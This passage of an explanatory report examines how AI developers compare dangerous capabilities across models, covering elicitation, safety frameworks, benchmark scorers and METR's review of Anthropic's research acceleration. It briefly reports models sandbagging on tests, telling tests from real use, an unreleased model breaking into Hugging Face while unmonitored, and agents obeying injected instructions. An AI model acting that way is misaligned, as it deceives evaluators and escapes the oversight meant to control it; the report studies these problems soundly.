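| Releasing a model because it is weaker than one already judged safe | A dangerous model reaches the public with too little testing or protection | The company delays a harmless model for tests it didn't need |
| Relaxing safeguards because a rival has released something as dangerous without them | The company drops protections that were still preventing harm | Users put up with restrictions that no longer prevent much, and some move to the less careful rival |
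| Slowing down because the company leads the field | The leader carries on without showing that its models are safe | The leader waits while a less careful rival catches up |

Overrating a rival leads to less caution in every row. Independent retests have found little inflation in rivals' launch tables, even though developers publish the best figures they have. A company is more likely to err by underrating its own model, which has much the same effect on caution.

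### Releasing a model because it is weaker than another

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a method called relative capability assessment. A developer judges a new model's risk by comparing its scores with those of an already evaluated model. For example, the developer might check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model it previously judged safe to release.

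The comparison can justify a release in two ways. The new model may be less capable than one that is safe without safeguards. Or it may be about as capable as one that is safe because of particular safeguards, provided the developer gives the new model similar ones.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, this is usually enough for models behind the frontier. For stronger models, a developer can test for skills that experts think would-be attackers lack, or simulate much of an attack, for instance by having novices do a laboratory exercise with and without the model's help. Neither method requires a rival's score, but both cost far more than running a few benchmarks.

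Many relative assessments compare models from the same developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a smaller or adapted version of a model that didn't reach a threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar provision for "similarly safe or safer models", and METR (2025) included a section of that name in a template framework drawn mainly from the Code. Broadly, a developer can do less work on a new model if it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would make it riskier. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. Developers have this information about their own older models, but rarely about a competitor's closed model.

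The version of the argument that crosses company lines is "our model scores below theirs, so it adds no risk." It needs four premises:

1. Our model really is weaker than theirs on the chosen tests.
2. A model that is weaker on those tests is less able to cause harm.
3. Their model is acceptably safe.
4. If their model is acceptably safe, releasing a weaker one adds no risk.

### When a five-point gap is too small

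The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench among the benchmarks developers commonly use to assess how well a model can work autonomously. Suppose a company's new model solves 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a rival reports 75% for the reference model. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to about 11 points, so the new model might reach 81% with a better scaffold.

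The reference model might improve too. The new model is weaker only if

(points missed on the new model) − (points missed on the reference model) < 5

If the testers underestimated the new model by 11 points and the rival underestimated its own model by 2, the models' best scores are 81% and 77%, and the argument fails.

Running both models in the same scaffold doesn't fully solve this. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 in the Center for AI Safety's shared scaffold, but OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 was high enough to close the gap. The shared scaffold made the comparison fair, but an attacker would use whatever tools worked best.

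A company that finds no *significant* improvement over the reference model hasn't shown that its new model is no stronger, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. If the new model scores one point lower with a margin of error of five points, it could still be four points stronger. To support the claim that it is no stronger, the whole margin of error around the score difference has to lie below zero, or below a small allowance that the company fixed in advance.

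### Why weak elicitation errs towards danger

A test result gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a test computer may lack the ability, but it may also have lacked a tool, run out of tokens, refused the task or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging).

OpenAI tries to reduce the shortfall by testing with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and versions of the model that almost never refuse. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says the same. Elicitation is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected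 before release.

Weak elicitation of the new model makes it look safer than it is. Weak elicitation of the reference model makes the comparison too strict, because it lowers the score that the new model must stay under. Memorised answers make a new model look more dangerous, but in a reference model they raise that limit and let stronger models pass. A company therefore needs a high estimate of its own model's capability and a low estimate of the rival's. Launch tables don't provide these, because they give a single figure for each model.

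A company also has an incentive to score high at a launch and low in a safety assessment, where a low score saves it work. If a model scores higher on a benchmark in the launch table than in the safety assessment, the safety testers have probably left something out.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If those models couldn't have helped, the companies spent money and turned away some legitimate biology questions unnecessarily. But a company can loosen a safeguard later, while it can't undo an attack or recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

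In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing. Drawing on the chief scientist's account, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company wasn't running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI misjudged its own model, on which it could run any test it liked, and developers have much less evidence when they judge a rival's model.

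### From a lower score to a lower risk

Even if the new model really is weaker on the tests, they may not measure the ability that matters. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risks. For example, developers usually test hacking with "capture the flag" puzzles, which cover only part of what a real attack involves. A model can also gain a new kind of ability without a higher general score. A model that answers fewer biology questions than another might still be more dangerous if it can correct a novice's laboratory work from photographs and the other can't.

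The forum also mentions perplexity as a possible measure. Using it could lead to a large mistake, because OpenAI's o1 would have passed as no more capable than GPT-4o in a comparison based on loss alone.

The rival's model may be acceptably safe only because the rival blocks dangerous requests and bans people who make them. A weaker model without those protections could then do more harm. This applies especially to open-weight models, because users can train away refusals and outsiders can't monitor how they use the models. The rival may also have misjudged its model's safety. If a second company relies on that judgment, and a third relies on the second's, both copy the mistake without assessing the risk directly.

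Comparisons can drift in a similar way inside one company. The forum accepts modest increases over a previously evaluated model when both are far from a threshold. If each of five successive releases scores three points above the last, every step looks modest, but the fifth model is 15 points above the last fully assessed model. Some developers guard against this by deciding in advance how large an increase, or how much time, will trigger a fuller assessment. This works only if they measure both from the last model they fully assessed.

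The final premise, that a weaker model adds no risk, is plausible for some kinds of misuse, because a weaker model gives an attacker little if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a stronger one. But an attacker could still combine two models with different strengths, such as one that is good at ideas and another that is good at carrying them out.

The premise fails for accidents and loss of control, because a rival's model doesn't make a company's own model less likely to sabotage the company's work or escape from a test. If ten companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. That is almost ten times the risk from one model, even though each company could truthfully say that its model is no more dangerous than the others.

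The argument is therefore sound mainly when a model is well behind the reference model on several relevant tests, has safeguards at least as strong, and poses a risk through misuse. Being slightly behind a rival's leading model is not enough.

### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities in the same area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Even when OpenAI doesn't lower its requirements, the internal group that reviews its safeguards considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

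This decision depends less on exact scores than a release based on relative capability does. OpenAI needs to know whether the rival's model has crossed a threshold, so a lower bound on the model's ability is enough. If testers can get the model to carry out a dangerous task, it has the ability, even if they tested everything else badly. Safeguards are harder to compare. A company can try to get past a rival's refusals, but it can't see how the rival monitors accounts or protects its model from theft.

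The argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can use another developer's model. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. One weakness is that the least careful developer sets the reference point. If every company stayed slightly more protective than the least protective one, all of them could end up close to its level. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds. The clause may also change soon, since Constantin reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

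Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the same reasoning "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models unavoidably pose. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high but relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how the comparison affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total is small.

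Anthropic's procedure makes the comparison visible but sets no standard for how good the comparison has to be, so a table of scores copied from launch announcements could satisfy the procedure.

### Slowing down because a company is ahead

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could ensure safety, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

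In its place, Anthropic made commitments that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
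- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.

These commitments require evidence that is harder to get than a benchmark score. To show that no rival will soon have such a model, Anthropic would need to know about models that other companies haven't released and perhaps haven't finished training. Public scores can at most rule out a lead. On Epoch AI's index, for example, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 was too small to be significant.

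Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The most likely one may be covered by neither commitment, with several companies close together and at least one of them unable to show that its models are safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but hasn't promised to, so it is free to continue if it lacks evidence about its rivals. Under the opposite default, a company would delay unless it could show that a rival was close. The developer would then bear the consequences of poor information, but the rule could also hold back a careful company that was actually behind.

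### Legal duties and shared limits

Legal duties have so far relied heavily on computing power, which companies can count in the same way. OpenAI notes that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike its *Preparedness Framework*. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development.

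None of these numbers depends on a prompt or scaffold. But compute is an indirect measure of danger, and the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense.

A legal capability threshold would have the same problems as launch tables. Suppose a law requires a regulator's approval for any model that scores above 80% on a hacking test. Two equally capable models score 78% in company A's setup and 84% in company B's. Company B has to wait for approval while company A releases its model without review. If both setups overstate capability, harmless models could be held back, and if both understate it, dangerous models could be released without review. Companies would also have a reason to score low, most easily by putting less effort into elicitation.

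The effect of a law limiting how fast capabilities could grow would also depend on the scale used to measure them. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks far larger in time horizons than on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, so a cap on yearly growth could allow the step on one scale and forbid it on the other. OpenAI's proposal for common limits among developers does not raise this problem yet because it leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

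### Thresholds that need no rival's score

A company can avoid most of these comparisons by describing a dangerous ability directly and testing for it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding doesn't depend on how good rivals' models are at hacking. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses fixed thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. For each level, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended minimum security that it thought the whole field should apply.

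Applying a fixed threshold still requires good elicitation, but it doesn't require two companies to test in the same way. A company can also allow for what its tests may have missed. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out.

The baseline for such a threshold also needs a fixed date. OpenAI's biological threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If companies instead measured help against whatever was on the market, each dangerous release, including a rival's, would make the next one look less harmful.

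Fixed thresholds are weak because companies interpret their own. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Comparing models across developers could at least reveal when one company calls a model safe and another calls a similar one dangerous.

### Anthropic's finding about its own pace

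Tracking one company's progress doesn't require a rival's scores either. If Anthropic's tests always overstated its models' capabilities by the same amount on its capability scale, the measured rate of progress would still be right even though the scores were too high. But a change in test setup between releases could be mistaken for a change in the rate of progress.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research relies on such a trend. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Twice the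 rate means two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind its models normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it "made a determination that we have met this threshold". According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the company is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first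 concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns a single model.

The measured trend was too close to the threshold to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

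Relying on expectations also gives earlier warning. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished, and Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, and that the filing gives neither the size nor the timing of the expected acceleration.

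If Anthropic responded to an acceleration that turned out not to be real, it would mainly lose the money and time it spent on stronger security and monitoring. Without those protections, it would be running increasingly automated research during a real acceleration, so it makes sense to act before the trend is certain.

Anthropic could reach this finding without knowing anything about its rivals, but it needs to know about them to decide what to do next. If it will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, its commitment to delay depends on whether a competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications. Whether a competitor is close depends on unreleased models, which no launch table or public index covers.

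## Do published safety evaluations let outsiders compare dangerous capabilities?

Outsiders learn about a model's dangerous abilities mostly from the system card, or model report, that its developer publishes. In these documents, the largest developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computers, or carry out AI research with little human help. The results are harder to compare across companies than the scores in launch tables.

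Outsiders struggle to compare dangerous capabilities partly because the test questions are often secret. Anyone can read the questions in GPQA Diamond, but a good question about making a pathogen may teach the reader something dangerous, and a published question can end up in training data. Companies also build or commission their own tests. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a test of 33 private bioweapons questions that isn't in the reports OpenAI and Google published that spring.

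Human baselines differ too. A model's score of 50% on a virology test is alarming if specialists score 30% but much less so if they score 80%, so readers need to know which specialists took the test and under what conditions.

Safeguards can also make a more capable model score lower than a weaker one. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions but refuses a third of them, regardless of whether it could answer them. It scores 40%. A weaker model that never refuses and scores 45% therefore appears more dangerous. Two companies' scores are comparable only if both companies switched refusals off or both report how often their model refused.

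### Three reports and one checklist

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what a report should disclose. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with people from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks.

| Category | What a report should state |
|---|---|
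| Threat relevance | The threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the marking scheme, who or what marked the answers, and how well markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out the model's ability |
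| Performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how their test differed, or a reason for using another comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, predictions for future models, the time allowed for reading the results before release, and any disagreements |

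Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the ratings, voted on the few remaining disagreements, and sent the results to the companies for comment. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so the researchers counted 23 in their summary.

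OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test and Google at most 5 of 19. A developer that copied the best practices from all three reports would have at least partially met 16 of the 23 criteria, so developers could easily close much of the gap.

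None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's 33 questions test factual recall or planning. A low score could also mean either that the model is weak or that it was poorly tested, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the elicitation conditions.

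The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well models find problems in laboratory work, shows how much the missing details can matter. All three companies reported results on it, but OpenAI and Google used a version with a single correct answer per question, while Anthropic used a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five on the first version and one time in 31 on the second, if any combination of one or more options could be correct.

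OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier form of a test created by SecureBio, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio ran both models on the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form may have been saturated. Changing the form lowered o3's score by 15 points and o1's by 24, more than the nine-point gap between the models, although the question set also changed slightly. OpenAI named the form it used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the result. SecureBio recommended the harder form only after OpenAI had published its report.

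Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder form of VCT.

Reed and colleagues studied only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and McCaslin was also STREAM's lead author. But the researchers chose companies that were already unusually open about these tests. Some other developers published too little on chemical and biological risks to allow a comparison, or published no report for their flagship models.

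### What readers don't learn about the testers

STREAM mostly covers the test itself, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances around it, such as who did the testing, who paid them and what they could see. The researchers rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers, government institutes and independent testers, on three general principles and six features. Each item got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

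Of the six features, the reports scored highest on what the testers evaluated (1.25 on average) and how they did it (1.15). They averaged 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the company chose the testers and what the testers received in return. Seven reports gave some information about access, computing resources or time, but none did so comprehensively. Only three covered integrity at all, and they tended to describe the people who provided the human baseline instead of the evaluators. No report stated when its findings would become out of date.

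These omissions make results hard to compare. If one team finds no dangerous capability after three days with a public version of a model, and another finds none after three months with a version that never refuses, the second result is much stronger evidence of safety. Yet both might appear in a system card as "no significant capability found".

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks on outside review by stating that there was none and explaining why. The three-step scale is also coarse. Company secrecy doesn't fully explain the low score for access, though, since that score includes reports by METR and the British and American government institutes. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, only two called for reports to disclose what access and resources the testers had.

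### The same answers under five scorers

Companies also test whether a model complies with harmful requests. These results reflect whether the model refuses as well as what it can do, and they usually depend on a second AI model that grades the answers.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, split each of five popular harm benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale). They ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts, collected one response per prompt, and scored every response with all five scorers. This gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer, five of which were the benchmarks as published.

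The table shows how the five scorers marked the models' answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real attempt to answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer without a refusal | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
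| HEx-PHI | An answer that clearly breaks a usage policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

Two companies could therefore report 12% and 97% unsafe answers for the same model. Across the experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). This difference is only suggestive, since it held for 8 of the 13 models.

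The safest and least safe models were mostly the same across scorers. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models deliberately modified to remove refusals always ranked among the four least safe. Rankings varied much more for models fine-tuned for a particular field. One finance model shifted by nine places depending on the setup, while a medical model and another finance model each shifted by six. For a bank or hospital choosing between such models, the published ranking could depend largely on the benchmark.

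Different benchmarks also ranked the models much more similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, than on privacy, at 0.29. Judges can recognise help with a scam fairly easily, but an explanation of how surveillance cameras collect personal data might either educate people or help someone violate their privacy.

The experiment tested 13 small open models and didn't cover biological weapons. It also can't show whether the judge model or its instructions caused the differences between scorers. Tests with fixed answers, such as the multiple-choice forms of VCT, don't require judging free text, but OpenAI's long-form questions on biological risk do.

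### When a failure counts as safety

A model can also look safe because it isn't very capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether other agents' recorded actions are unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Only 18 models had usable results on the first three benchmarks, and only five had them on AgentDojo.

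The models' rankings differed sharply between benchmarks. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, 17th on InjecAgent, and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of Llama's high score may reflect a lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano ranked first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm.

R-Judge has an additional problem with its main score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

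F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

These benchmarks measure different behaviour, so they can disagree without being bad tests. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of harmful compliance across 19 models and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the strength of the agreement is very uncertain. Each model also had only one run per benchmark.

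The study also shows that comparing only a few models can mislead. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to involve a trade-off when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a pattern across a few models in a system card could easily be chance.

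### What METR could see at Anthropic

Tests of autonomous research have largely stopped distinguishing between the newest models. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). The company therefore relies more on internal trends and on what its staff say, which are even harder for outsiders to compare.

Staff surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the sample size, wording and broad questions of the report's staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a confidential supplement with survey questions and monitoring results that readers of the public report didn't have.

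METR's later work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can vary. In September, METR (2026) summarised a pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report. In November, METR published its much deeper study of research acceleration.

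| Assessment | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests of METR's own over ten working days | Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version |
| October, misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
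| November, acceleration | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of what METR found most informative |

METR took no payment for the November study, and Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data Mowshowitz lists include training metrics, computing power, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

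Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. This let METR place models that were never released publicly on the same timeline as public ones. The public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, but the internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible.

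Access also helped METR weigh possible causes of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those answers little weight and estimated that model progress had sped up only about twofold.

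Even this study depended on Anthropic's own measurements. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the benchmarks in its own setup. Its estimated factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's capability index had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Eleven weeks inside one company couldn't settle which explanation is right, because that also depends on how the other companies trained and tested their models.

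### Hazard and competition

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. A detailed biological test could show an attacker which steps are difficult and how to get past them, and a full description of the best elicitation method could also serve as instructions for misuse.

These reasons justify hiding most questions, but not the number of questions, the model version, the number of runs or whether refusals were on. A company can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question, as OpenAI has done. Under STREAM, a developer can still get credit for a detail it withholds on security grounds if a third party confirms it.

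The competitive argument for redaction is stronger for METR's study than for an ordinary benchmark. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of how AI speeds up research could help less careful companies speed up their own, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

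METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on hidden evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Competition is a less convincing reason for some of the differences between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public version of the August report put the speed-up below two, although Anthropic said it had become less confident about this. According to Brinsa, the private version placed the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that sentence would have let the public know that Anthropic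 might already have crossed its own threshold, while giving rivals almost no help in building a better model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, so publishing the sentence need not have caused alarm.

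## Would standards, shared records or outside testers make comparisons sound?

To make scores easier to compare, researchers have started to collect published results in one place, governments have written guidance on testing, and several organisations now run their own tests on many developers' models.

### One format for every result

Every Eval Ever, the database run by Batzner and colleagues, converts published results to one file format. A record has fields for the settings, the scoring rule, the service that ran the model, and whether the tester also developed the model. Contributors had added more than 200,000 results by May 2026.

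The format requires very few of these fields, since a stricter one would exclude most existing results. If a source doesn't give the temperature, the record leaves it blank instead of using a default value. Nobody can edit a record once the maintainers accept it, and if two scores for one model conflict, both stay in the database. A record can also link to a file with the model's answer to every question, which makes paired comparisons possible.

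*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site that draws on this database and warns readers about missing settings and conflicting scores. By June 2026 the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its software first has to work out which records belong together, because one source may call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". This matching can combine results from different versions, since "gpt-4-0613" refers to one dated version of GPT-4 and the other two names may refer to another.

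The software also traces each score to a particular test. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH" refers to the accuracy Artificial Analysis measured on MATH-500.

### A warning at five points

When the site has two or more scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, it warns readers if

highest score − lowest score > 5% of the scale

On a test scored from 0 to 100, the site's threshold for displaying a warning is a 5-point gap between reported scores. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). Because this gap is 14.2 points, or 71 of the 500 problems, the site displays a warning and lists any settings known to differ.

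The table applies the same rule to that pair and to four others from earlier sections.

| Model and benchmark | Two reported scores | Gap | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, MMLU | 63.7 and 48.8 | 14.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5, MATH-500 | 98.9 and 84.7 | 14.2 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | 65 and 55 | 10 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 88.7 and 87.2 | 1.5 | No |
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7 and 84.5 | 1.2 | No |

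The rule misses the GPT-4o case, although those 1.5 points made up most of the model's apparent lead over Claude 3 Opus. It can also raise false alarms. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so two runs that differ by two correct answers are 6.7 points apart, a gap that chance can easily produce. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance. Comparing each gap with its margin of error would work better, but many records don't contain enough information to calculate that margin.

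### How much is missing

For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lack at least one setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the maximum reply length. The temperature is missing for 93.9%. The site also checks agentic benchmark records for the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, and no record has either.

Records of developers' own results look the least complete. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of this gap may come from the way people copy scores. Anthropic reported the number of trials and the reasoning budget in its notes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, but a contributor who copies only the headline figure omits those details.

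Scores often conflict when the site can compare them. It had 181 cases where several organisations reported scores on the same metric, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also give a rate of 7.2%, based on about 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, but most of those pairs presumably had no two scores on the same metric. The 52% is therefore the better guide to how often comparable reports disagree, though the 181 cases aren't a random sample of all benchmark results.

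The strongest objection to shared records is that they reveal differences without removing them. A reader who sees the warning about GPT-5 learns that two figures conflict, but not which one to compare with a rival's score. And in 98.2% of pairs only one party has reported a score, so no conflict can show up.

Even with shared records, adjusting every model's score by the amount a harness usually adds or subtracts would not reliably correct for differences in setup. EleutherAI's older method, for example, lowered LLaMA 65B's MMLU score but raised GPT-NeoX's.

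### Guidance from governments

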